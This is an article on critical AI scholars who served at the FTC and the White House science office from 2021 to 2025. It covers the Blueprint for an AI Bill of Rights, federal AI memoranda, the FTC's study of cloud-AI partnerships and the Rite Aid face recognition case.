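# Critical AI Scholars in the Biden Administration: Their Work at the Federal Trade Commission and the White House Science Office

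## The scholars, their posts and the powers of each office

Nine people whose earlier work dealt with the harms of data-driven technology held posts in President Joe Biden's administration between 2021 and 2025. Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Stephanie Nguyen and Alvaro Bedoya worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, mainly through investigations and legal action against companies. Alondra Nelson, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Sorelle Friedler and Deirdre Mulligan worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and cannot make binding rules. OSTP's best-known work on AI in these years was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper published on 4 October 2022.

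The nine never formed a single team. Some had left before others arrived, and only one of them could vote on a lawsuit.

### Critical AI scholarship

Most of the nine came out of critical AI scholarship, whose researchers study AI in terms of discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power, and ask who is harmed and who decides. A critical scholar studying a hiring program would ask how accurate it is, but also which applicants it turns away, whether they can contest the result, and who profits from selling it. *Field Theory* (2026), an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, traces such questions to Max Weber on rationalisation and W. E. B. Du Bois on technology and inequality. The technology need not be sophisticated to matter. In an interview for Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), Venkatasubramanian said that a spreadsheet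 whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as an advanced AI system that does the same.

He and Friedler reached this position from computer science. The publication list of Friedler (2025) has a dozen peer-reviewed papers by the two of them, with various colleagues, between 2015 and the spring of 2021. An early one, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), starts from the US legal doctrine under which a rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it falls much harder on one group. Regulators had a rule of thumb for spotting this, and the paper put it as a formula:

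P(good outcome | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(good outcome | everyone else) ≤ 0.8

If a lender's program approves 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6, well below the threshold. Removing race from the data may not help, because the program can still discriminate if a person's group can be predicted from the remaining data, such as postcode, school and spending. The paper used how accurately the group could be predicted as a test.

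*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) examined software that sends patrols to districts where police have already recorded crime. Those patrols record more crime, which leads the software to send more patrols, and it can keep choosing the same district almost regardless of the true crime rates. A year later, two of the paper's co-authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, joined the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and others in writing *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which argued against treating fairness as a property of software alone, separate from the courts or employers that use it.

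Whittaker formed her view of AI while working at Google. TIME reported that around 2013 someone there pitched her a machine-learning system to predict genocides, and she asked how anyone would define genocide for it. She came to see AI as dependent on data and computing power that only the richest companies had. She later helped lead staff protests over alleged sexual harassment and Google's military AI work, and quit in 2019, accusing the company of retaliation, which Google denied. She had also co-founded the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, which describes her research as concerned with power and the political economy behind commercial computing. Kak and West worked there too. According to the FTC, Kak, a lawyer by training, had recently studied algorithmic accountability and the regulation of biometrics such as face recognition, while West studied technology, labour and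 the accountability of platforms. This group saw biased programs as one result of a market in which a few firms hold the data.

Nelson is a sociologist of science and technology who wrote *The Social Life of DNA*. She told Ghaziani (2024), in *Lead with Your Heart*, that in 2016 she began a book on President Obama's science policy and spent three years interviewing the people who had made that policy. Some of these people, who had become her contacts, were working on the presidential campaign in 2020.

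The label fits the other three more loosely. Mulligan, a lawyer and Berkeley professor, had studied how regulatory choices shape privacy and content moderation, and how people define "responsible AI", according to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*. Her work is close to critical scholarship but more concerned with how rules work than with who owns the industry. Bedoya, a privacy lawyer, had been chief counsel to Senator Al Franken and then founded Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, which investigated face surveillance and the surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Alvaro Bedoya*. Nguyen was a designer and user researcher. The FTC lists among her earlier projects inquiries into discriminatory car-insurance pricing and privacy harms from mental health apps.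 These topics overlap with critical scholarship, but she approached them as someone who builds and tests products.

### Posts and dates

| Name | Previous post | Government title | Dates | Present or latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Faculty director, AI Now Institute | Senior advisor on AI to the FTC chair | November 2021 – September 2022 | President, Signal Foundation |
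| Amba Kak | Director of global policy, AI Now Institute | Senior advisor on AI, FTC | November 2021 – 2022 | Co-executive director, AI Now Institute |
| Sarah Myers West | Research scholar, AI Now Institute | Senior advisor on AI, FTC | From November 2021, one term | AI Now Institute (managing director in an undated biography) |
| Stephanie Nguyen | US Digital Service; earlier MIT Media Lab and Consumer Reports | Chief technologist, FTC | Acting from October 2021; full title from 3 October 2022; since departed | Federal alumni fellow, Georgetown Law (2025) |
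| Alvaro Bedoya | Founding director, Center on Privacy & Technology, Georgetown Law | FTC commissioner | May 2022 – June 2025 | Senior adviser, American Economic Liberties Project |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study | Principal deputy director for science and society, and acting director, OSTP | 2021 – 2023 | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Computer science professor, University of Utah, then Brown University | Assistant director for science and justice, OSTP | May 2021 – August 2022 | Professor and centre director, Brown University |
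| Sorelle Friedler | Associate professor of computer science, Haverford College | Assistant director for data and democracy, OSTP | July 2021 – December 2022 | Professor, Haverford College |
| Deirdre Mulligan | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Deputy, then principal deputy, US chief technology officer, OSTP | February 2023 – about January 2025 | Professor, University of California, Berkeley |

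The three AI Now researchers arrived together. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) dates the announcement to 19 November 2021. They may have left at different times. Whittaker went to Signal, the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app, and was still its president in November 2026, according to Strobl's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). The AI Now Institute gives only the year 2022 for the end of Kak's term, and *Sarah Myers West*, a biography from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, gives no end date for West's.

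President Trump fired Bedoya in March 2025, and Bedoya fought the dismissal before resigning in June, according to Privacy Daily's *Ex-FTC Commissioner Bedoya Joins Antitrust Organization* (2025), so either month can be given as the end of his tenure. Brown University's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* dates Venkatasubramanian's appointment to the academic year 2021–2022, but it lasted slightly longer. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022) reported a 15-month appointment that officially ended on 15 August 2022, which would put its start in May 2021.

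FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs* reports that Mulligan became OSTP's deputy chief technology officer for policy in February 2023 and moved up when Macgillivray, her superior, left. Axios (2023) called her principal deputy on 17 August. The archived White House website still lists her in that post and as director of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI policy. She therefore probably stayed until the administration ended in January 2025, or close to it.

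### What each office can do

The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. Under the Act, the commission can call a practice unfair to consumers only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under a 1983 commission policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Neither test mentions AI, so the commission could apply both to algorithms without waiting for Congress, provided that it could show the injury or the misleading claim. The commission has seldom used the ban on unfair methods of competition on its own. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador was proposing to revive this standalone use,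 as Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reported.

An FTC case usually starts with staff lawyers, who can demand documents and testimony. They take their findings to the commissioners, who vote on whether to file a complaint, either before the agency's own administrative judge or in federal court. Many companies settle first. A settlement produces an order that binds only that company, but breaking the order can bring heavy fines. The changes a settlement requires in a company's conduct matter more than the money, because the commission usually cannot impose a fine for a first breach of Section 5, and in April 2021 the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, stopped it from using its usual route in federal court to win refunds for consumers.

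The commission can also write rules against unfair or deceptive practices that bind a whole industry, but Congress requires so many procedural steps that a rule can take years. Finally, it can open a 6(b) study, in which it orders companies to hand over information without accusing them of breaking the law. All these powers are aimed at businesses. Section 5 does not cover banks, most non-profits or government agencies, so the FTC could do little about a welfare office or police department that used a bad algorithm.

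Congress created OSTP in 1976. Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* says its remit covers advising the president on science and technology, in fields from health to national security, and leading policy across the federal government. OSTP could address welfare, policing, hiring and medicine in a single document, but it could not fine or sue anyone or order another department to change its software. It had to rely on the president to issue an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget to instruct agencies, a regulator to use its own powers, or Congress to pass a law. Venkatasubramanian listed regulation, industry practice and guidance on what governments will build as the ways to advance the Blueprint, but OSTP had no regulatory power itself.

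The science office's staffing was also improvised. Nelson held a post that the administration had created to bring social science into federal science policy, and Friedler was the first person to hold her job title. Friedler's CV lists two grants from 2021–2022 for "OSTP Data and Democracy Support", $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation. Private foundations therefore seem to have helped support a White House post on AI and civil rights.

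### Votes, advice and persuasion

Of the nine, only Bedoya held a power the law gave him personally. The president nominates up to five FTC commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. They decide by majority vote and can publish dissents. The law also protected them from being fired over policy until the Supreme Court removed that protection in June 2026. According to IAPP's *Bedoya sworn in at FTC*, Bedoya filled the fifth seat and gave the Democrats their majority. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, therefore could not win a party-line vote for roughly the first six of the ten months Whittaker spent at the agency.

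Commissioner Bedoya's published statements are better evidence of what he added than his votes are, because they record reasons that his colleagues did not necessarily share. No single vote changes the result when all five commissioners agree. Each majority vote is necessary in a three-to-two decision, but another Democratic appointee might well have voted as Bedoya did.

Khan could hire advisers without any such vote. The FTC's announcement placed Whittaker, Kak and West in an "informal AI Strategy Group" that would offer "insight and advice". They could not file a complaint or approve a settlement, and advice of this kind normally stays confidential. If the commission adopts a position that AI Now had argued for in print, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Whittaker persuaded Khan or whether Khan hired Whittaker because the two already agreed. Nguyen had more management responsibility,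 since she set up the FTC's Office of Technology, its in-house team of technologists, but she had no vote on the cases her staff supported.

At the White House, the scholars' work was persuasion. Nelson led the Blueprint's "drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption", according to the Center for American Progress's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. The think tank employed Nelson at the time, so its account may favor her. Hendrix and Tucker (2026), in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, introduced her more modestly as "an architect" of the document. In interagency review, other departments read a draft and press for changes, so a published sentence may be the scholars' own wording or a concession made to win another department's consent.

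Friedler's CV lists OSTP as the Blueprint's author and names no individual. The companion essay released the same day is credited to Nelson, Friedler and their colleague Ami Fields-Meyer. Venkatasubramanian's appointment ended seven weeks before the Blueprint was published, but he returned for the ceremony. Mulligan joined OSTP four months after publication and said on her appointment that she would help in "advancing the privacy and equity priorities" set out in the Blueprint.

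## The rights-based approach at the White House

OSTP first made its case publicly on 8 October 2021, in a WIRED op-ed by Nelson and Eric Lander, the president's science adviser and OSTP's director. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* that programs trained on past decisions repeat past prejudice. A mortgage program can learn that certain postcodes correlate with race and poverty, and so carry decades of housing discrimination into new loans. They blamed unsuitable data, patchy auditing and development teams with too few perspectives, and considered such a system no more acceptable than a harmful drug or car.

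They wrote that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested four rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm does harm. They proposed enforcing these rights through new laws, conditions on federal contractors, and a government refusal to buy products that violated them. Congress passed no such law, and the binding federal rules that later drew on this project covered only the government's own use of AI.

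### How OSTP wrote the Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) spent the next year collecting views. It lists six public panels, run with think tanks and advocacy groups, on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. It also received 130 responses to a request for information on biometrics, the technologies that identify people or infer things about them from faces, voices or movements. Respondents included Clearview AI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Teamsters union. Two listening sessions on the same subject drew more than 300 people. On the equal-opportunity panel, which included a tenants' organiser and the head of a hiring-software firm, some speakers objected to the use of criminal records and old evictions to deny people housing. The list of participants shows that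 companies were able to give their views, but not whose advice OSTP took.

Negotiation was slower inside the government. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that it took time to make everyone there comfortable with the text. He said OSTP tried out ideas from the draft on agencies writing their own guidance, to see whether the advice made sense to them. He also recalled some early resistance from colleagues, who asked why the team was so negative about technology.

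Nelson set the direction in the op-ed and led the drafting and the review by other departments. She also ran the office for much of 2022, after Lander resigned. Venkatasubramanian worked on the text as part of a team and argued inside the government against defining AI. Friedler's part is harder to establish. She signed the launch statement with Nelson and Fields-Meyer, which suggested that a project manager could use the Blueprint as a checklist and a parent could use it as a set of questions for a school. Some of the Blueprint's passages on feedback loops in predictive policing and on data that can stand in for race or sex also resemble research that she and Venkatasubramanian had published. This suggests their influence but does not prove that either of them wrote those passages.

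### Automated systems, not AI

OSTP's finished *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) runs to 73 pages, most of them a "technical companion" with examples of harm and practical steps. It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. The document defines a system as automated if it uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, or collect data about people. A spreadsheet that ranks benefit claimants would be covered, while a neural network that sharpens holiday photographs probably would not. The definition leaves out "passive" infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

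Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix several reasons for not defining AI. Use of the label changes over time, and researchers in computer vision and machine learning once avoided it because it had a bad reputation. A vendor can also evade regulation by calling logistic regression, an old statistical method, AI when selling it and something else when a regulator asks. Finally, he said the label directs attention to the method, when the government ought to be asking "who's hurting". Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who joined the same interview, added that many of the programs that decide mortgages and car loans are quite simple. Both men thought the European Union was struggling with its own definition.

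The Blueprint's impact test covers automated systems that could "meaningfully" affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, but it sets no threshold for "meaningfully". This matters little in a white paper, but a company facing a fine would want to know whether its system was covered. When officials wrote binding rules, they went back to defining AI and used the impact test to identify the uses that needed safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a definition that Congress had already written into law, and the EU settled on one in 2024.

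### The five principles and a rejected tenant

The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems; protection from algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Its examples include tenant-screening programs, so a hypothetical case involving one can show what the principles would require.

Ana applies for an apartment. The landlord buys a score from a screening company, whose program combines credit history, criminal records and eviction filings. The landlord rejects her because she scores 560 and the cut-off is 600. One of the eviction cases in her file belongs to another woman with the same name.

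Under the first principle, the company would have tested the program before selling it, under conditions close to real use, and compared it with how landlords chose tenants before. It would also have had to justify each kind of data. A historical link between eviction filings and unpaid rent would not be enough by itself. The company would need research showing that filings affect whether a tenant pays, or at least a reasonable expectation that they are useful. Reusing criminal records to judge tenants would need extra scrutiny, including of whether it benefits the people it affects. If the program failed these tests, the company should be prepared not to release it.

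To check for discrimination, the company would look for proxies, such as a previous postcode that stands in for race, and remove them where it could. It would then compare results across groups. Suppose the program passes 72% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants. The company would look for a version with a smaller gap, and reconsider using the program if it could not narrow the gap adequately. The Blueprint sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule in Friedler and Venkatasubramanian's 2015 paper. The landlord would document any disparity and justify continuing to use the score. An independent evaluator should be able to check this work, and the company should publish its assessment whenever possible.

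The Blueprint's privacy provisions would affect this business the most. Ana should be able to see her file and correct the mistaken eviction, but the company should also audit its records instead of relying on her to find its errors. The Blueprint's main list of "sensitive domains" omits housing but includes criminal justice and personal finance. OSTP wrote that sensitive data, and data derived from them, should not be sold through data brokerage or similar agreements. The company sells a score built from credit and criminal records, which looks very much like derived data, so this passage, read literally, would threaten its whole product.

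The fourth principle would entitle Ana to know in advance that a program would score her, and who had made the program. With the rejection, or soon afterwards, she should receive an explanation of the factors that actually lowered her score. The number 560 alone would not be enough, because she could not tell from it that there was an eviction to dispute. Under the fifth principle, she could ask for a person to decide instead, "where appropriate", and could appeal to someone with the training and authority to overrule the score. That person would have to act before the apartment went to somebody else, and correct the record so that the next landlord did not receive the same error.

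Some of this was already law. The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination by landlords, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets rejected tenants learn which company supplied a report and dispute mistakes in it. The rest was advice, and if the landlord ignored it, Ana could not sue under the Blueprint, because its disclaimer rules out any enforceable right.

### Critics and replies

The first complaint was about the disclaimer that the document "does not constitute U.S. government policy". WRAL TechWire quoted WIRED's verdict that the document was "toothless" against the large technology companies. Venkatasubramanian answered that OSTP could not make rules, and that the document might never have appeared if the office had insisted on a law. He hoped that agencies and state legislatures would take up its ideas piece by piece. Engler thought such a statement carried more weight coming from the White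 House than from another company or institute. These replies explain why OSTP published a nonbinding document, but they do not show that a company earning money from an opaque product would change it voluntarily. In *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, researchers at the Brookings Institution doubted that it would and concluded that legislation might be the only way to enforce the rights.

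Engler also said the title was probably a "communications error", because readers who expect a bill of rights are bound to be disappointed by an advisory paper. Venkatasubramanian conceded only that the team "may have had one or two discussions" about it. The criticism seems fair, because although the name drew attention to the paper, it also suggested protections that people like Ana did not have.

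Civil liberties groups objected most to how the Blueprint treated police and security agencies. In The Record's *White House releases AI 'bill of rights' blueprint, calling for privacy protections*, ReNika Moore of the ACLU argued that the government had to enforce the rights in exactly these fields, where people's liberty is at stake. Brookings called the exemption perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation. It was a partial exemption, since the list of covered systems includes predictive policing and face recognition. But the disclaimer says that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, that police may need to withhold notice, and that national security bodies should follow their own safeguards. This fits poorly with the op-ed's analogy to the original Bill of Rights, which was written largely to restrain searches, arrests and prosecutions by the state. Venkatasubramanian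 himself told Hendrix that there was "very little governance" of the tools police use in investigations. The wording may have been necessary to get the other departments to agree.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had the opposite worry. In a statement that WRAL TechWire printed in full, it warned that some recommendations "could handcuff America's ability to compete" if policymakers turned them into rules, and that the definition of automated systems might include basic computing. It preferred voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was then preparing a framework for managing AI risks. The second half of the scope test partly addresses the concern about basic computing. On competitiveness, Venkatasubramanian compared the safeguards to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely. Neither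 side estimated the costs or benefits.

*Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) found that developers often lacked detailed guidance on how to follow such principles, because the methods were scattered through technical papers, and that the principles could conflict with one another. Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, co-wrote the paper. Two years after the Blueprint's release, he thought that its technical companion needed further guidance to supplement it.

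### Did agencies follow it?

Three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University tried to measure the Blueprint's effect on the government. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, began in October 2023 to search the public records of the 15 federal departments. Only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury, and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had taken steps in line with at least one principle since its release. (The paper names just two exceptions, which would make it thirteen.)

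The researchers could not connect those steps to the Blueprint. Many departments had started earlier. The health department, for example, issued a guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021, and the Treasury tied its appointment of a responsible AI official to an executive order that President Trump had signed in 2020. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave every department a new reason to act. Lage and colleagues judged the Blueprint's impact across the departments "limited to non-existent".

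That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, as they partly acknowledge. An official who borrows from a non-binding paper has no reason to cite it, and the researchers interviewed nobody. They did not systematically examine the departments' sub-units or independent agencies such as the FTC, and they left out companies and state governments. The agencies could also have influenced the Blueprint, because OSTP consulted them while drafting it and filled it with examples of work they had already begun.

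A few policy documents drew explicitly on the Blueprint. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, counted a Veterans Affairs framework that incorporated the Blueprint's principles and a California executive order on the state's use of generative AI that built on them. A measure before the Washington State Legislature affirmed the state's commitment to "examining and implementing" the Blueprint. The most important example was Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which was the Blueprint's main route into binding policy. Lage and colleagues missed this and treated the order as drawing attention away from the Blueprint.

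### From advice to orders

In Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. He required minimum practices for any government use that affected people's rights or safety (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Where appropriate, these had to include consulting the public, assessing data quality, reducing discrimination, giving notice that AI is in use, monitoring the system, and offering human review of adverse decisions. The order described these six practices as "derived from" both NIST's framework, which the Chamber preferred, and the Blueprint, which it had warned against.

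Biden was gentler with the private sector. He directed the health department to plan for AI in medicine, but only "encouraged" independent regulators to use their full powers. The order also called for guidance on how tenant screening, including the use of eviction and criminal records, might break existing housing and credit law. That guidance could help Ana use the rights she already had, but would not give her new ones.

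Mulligan had joined OSTP eight months before the order and became one of its main public advocates. She had spent most of her career among computer scientists, and she thought that regulation alone could not protect the public and that technology had to be designed to help protect it. Mulligan (2024), in *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, told a Washington conference that the order and OMB's draft guidance "further the principles" of the Blueprint. She also described her team's work with the justice and homeland security departments on face recognition and predictive algorithms in policing, the area where the Blueprint had been weakest. She told ACM (2024), the computer scientists' association, that her team's core mission was to bring technologists into the highest levels of policymaking. In the same interview she argued that individual control over data is no longer enough,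 because a company can infer sensitive facts about one person from what her friends share. In her speech she was defending her own administration, which she said was "hitting it out of the park". The speech is good evidence of what she worked on, but it does not show how much she shaped the order.

OMB issued the final rules, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December to apply the minimum practices to AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. They had to test systems in realistic conditions, assess and reduce discrimination, tell people about adverse decisions, and offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out. The list of uses presumed to affect rights included face recognition and risk scoring by police, so the memorandum bound federal law enforcement to rules that the Blueprint had only hinted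 at. National security systems and the intelligence agencies were exempt. Nelson, by then at the Center for American Progress, said that the administration had turned the blueprint "into a foundation".

These safeguards bound only federal agencies. A federal office that screened tenants with an algorithm had to follow them, but Ana's private landlord did not. Members of the public could not sue under the memorandum. OMB and agency leaders, who answered to the president, were responsible for enforcing it.

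### What was left after 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, a companion memorandum on buying AI.

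OMB replaced both that April. Its new memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, kept more of the old structure than the order's language might suggest. For "high-impact" uses, agencies still have to test systems before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, keep people in charge, and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using systems that fall short. OMB kept the requirements that any careful manager might want but dropped most of what had made the policy a civil rights policy: the separate duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions, and let them opt out.

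The fact that the rest survived is weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence. In a 2020 law, Congress had already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and Trump's own order that year had called for AI that was reliable, regularly monitored and accountable.

For private companies, the nearest equivalents in 2026 are state rules. Since January, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate or using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education and health care. From January 2027, businesses will have to give notice, explain decisions on request, and offer either an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person. But the California rules apply only where a program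 replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, whereas the Blueprint also covered programs that "aid" a decision. The California rules might not cover a landlord who weighed Ana's score along with her references and then made his own decision.

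## The enforcement approach at the FTC

Ana's landlord and the company that scored her were outside the White House's rules, but the FTC could investigate both under existing law. Under Lina Khan, the commission based its AI policy on that authority. In a list of its AI work from these years, the FTC (2025) said it had told industry that there was "no AI exception" to consumer protection law. Khan and her allies also argued that part of the problem was that a few companies controlled the data and computing power everyone else needed.

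In a speech in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, Bedoya argued that generative AI, meaning programs that produce text or images, was already regulated. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices applied to it, he said, as did civil rights, credit and product liability laws. But he did not think these laws were enough. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*, he called for a general privacy law and clearer rules for opaque decisions about jobs, housing and health care. He said he cared little if a program that fits virtual glasses to his face makes mistakes, but he did care about one that sets his pay, rejects his application for an apartment or denies coverage for treatment of an injury.

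Bedoya worried that generative AI would distract people from such programs. In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he described them as "simpler, but no less consequential". OSTP had reached much the same view when it based the Blueprint on effects on people instead of a definition of AI. At the same event, Bedoya cited a report by Britain's competition authority in naming skilled staff, computing power and access to the platforms customers use as possible market bottlenecks, and asked who controlled them. Whittaker had been making a similar point since her years at Google.

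### The AI Strategy Group

The fourth member of the AI Strategy Group, with Whittaker, Kak and West, was Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham University law professor who became Khan's senior advisor on technology. He was an expert on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The FTC announced that all four were joining its Office of Policy Planning, where they would work with the agency's technologists and policy staff.

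That announcement is most of the public record on the group. It does not connect the group with any case, rule or study, and the FTC's 2025 list of its AI work does not mention the group. Whittaker left in September 2022 and Kak's term ended that year, before the FTC opened its Office of Technology, sued Rite Aid, studied the AI partnerships or brought the Rytr case. Investigations can take years, so they may have commented on early stages of some of this work, and West and Sylvain may have stayed longer. But nothing published shows that the group changed a decision. A safer conclusion is that its members and the FTC's leaders held similar views.

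### The Office of Technology

In February 2023 the commission, including its one remaining Republican, Christine Wilson, voted 4–0 to create the Office of Technology. Nguyen told Popular Science (*The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*) that she would hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the number of technologists at the agency, which implies a staff of about two dozen to help police most of the economy. She wanted security engineers, data scientists, designers and specialists in advertising technology, and the office later took on investigative journalists too.

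The FTC gave the office three main tasks in an investigation: helping lawyers choose their methods, analysing the data and documents companies hand over, and helping design remedies. In a face recognition case, for example, a lawyer might ask how accurate the system is, while an engineer would also ask for the threshold for declaring a match and the logs showing what happened next. Tejas Narechania, a Berkeley law professor, told Popular Science that such expertise would save the FTC from relying for information on the companies it was supposed to scrutinize.

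The office's most substantial publication came from a 6(b) study of AI partnerships. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about three deals. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, which Alphabet owns. Nguyen's staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

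The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor has a $4 billion stake and gets most of its cash back as revenue, although it still has to pay for running the servers. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

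The investors also gained rights and information. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One document called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing that AI would need. The developers benefited too, mainly from discounts on computing power. Few of them could have afforded it without the discounts.

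The staff were concerned that these terms could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies secrets that they could use in competing products. The FTC offered some direct evidence of scarcity by quoting an employee of one cloud company, who complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding AI chips.

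The study did not establish that the deals had harmed competition, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Khan was more confident in the FTC's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". All five commissioners voted to publish, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on possible effects. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, they objected that a quick study of three deals was no basis for speculation, and advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Their criticism of the evidence was fair, since the contracts show what the investors were able to do but reveal little about whether rivals suffered. However, the commission had opened the study to learn about a market that was still forming, and a list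 of things to watch is a reasonable result.

### Rite Aid and the unfairness test

The commission's main test of the legal argument was a case about a much older kind of AI. On 19 December 2023 the FTC (2023) filed a complaint in federal court against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", and many of the pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones. Cameras in the stores compared each customer's face with those pictures. When the similarity score passed a threshold, the system sent an alert to employees' phones, usually without the score. Most database entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

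To call the practice unfair under Section 5, the FTC first had to allege substantial injury. It alleged that employees had followed, searched and expelled innocent customers, accused them of theft in front of their families, and kept some from buying medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another store, they called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Under FTC policy since 1980, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the searches and missed purchases carried more legal weight than the humiliation.

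The FTC next had to show that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. This was easier, because Rite Aid had not told customers about the system and had instructed employees not to reveal it. Finally, the FTC had to show that the injury outweighed any benefit to consumers or competition. The complaint covers this in one sentence and does not estimate how much theft the system prevented. A judge might have wanted more, but Rite Aid settled, so no court examined the point.

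The FTC did not argue that face recognition was unfair in itself. The alleged violation was using it without reasonable safeguards, and the list of missing ones is long:

- Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, even though its first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.
- It enrolled blurry and badly lit pictures, against its own policy.
- It kept almost no record that employees had completed the one or two hours of training they were supposed to receive.
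- It did not track false matches, and between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

Some of the errors would have been easy to spot. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. A picture added in the Bronx in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

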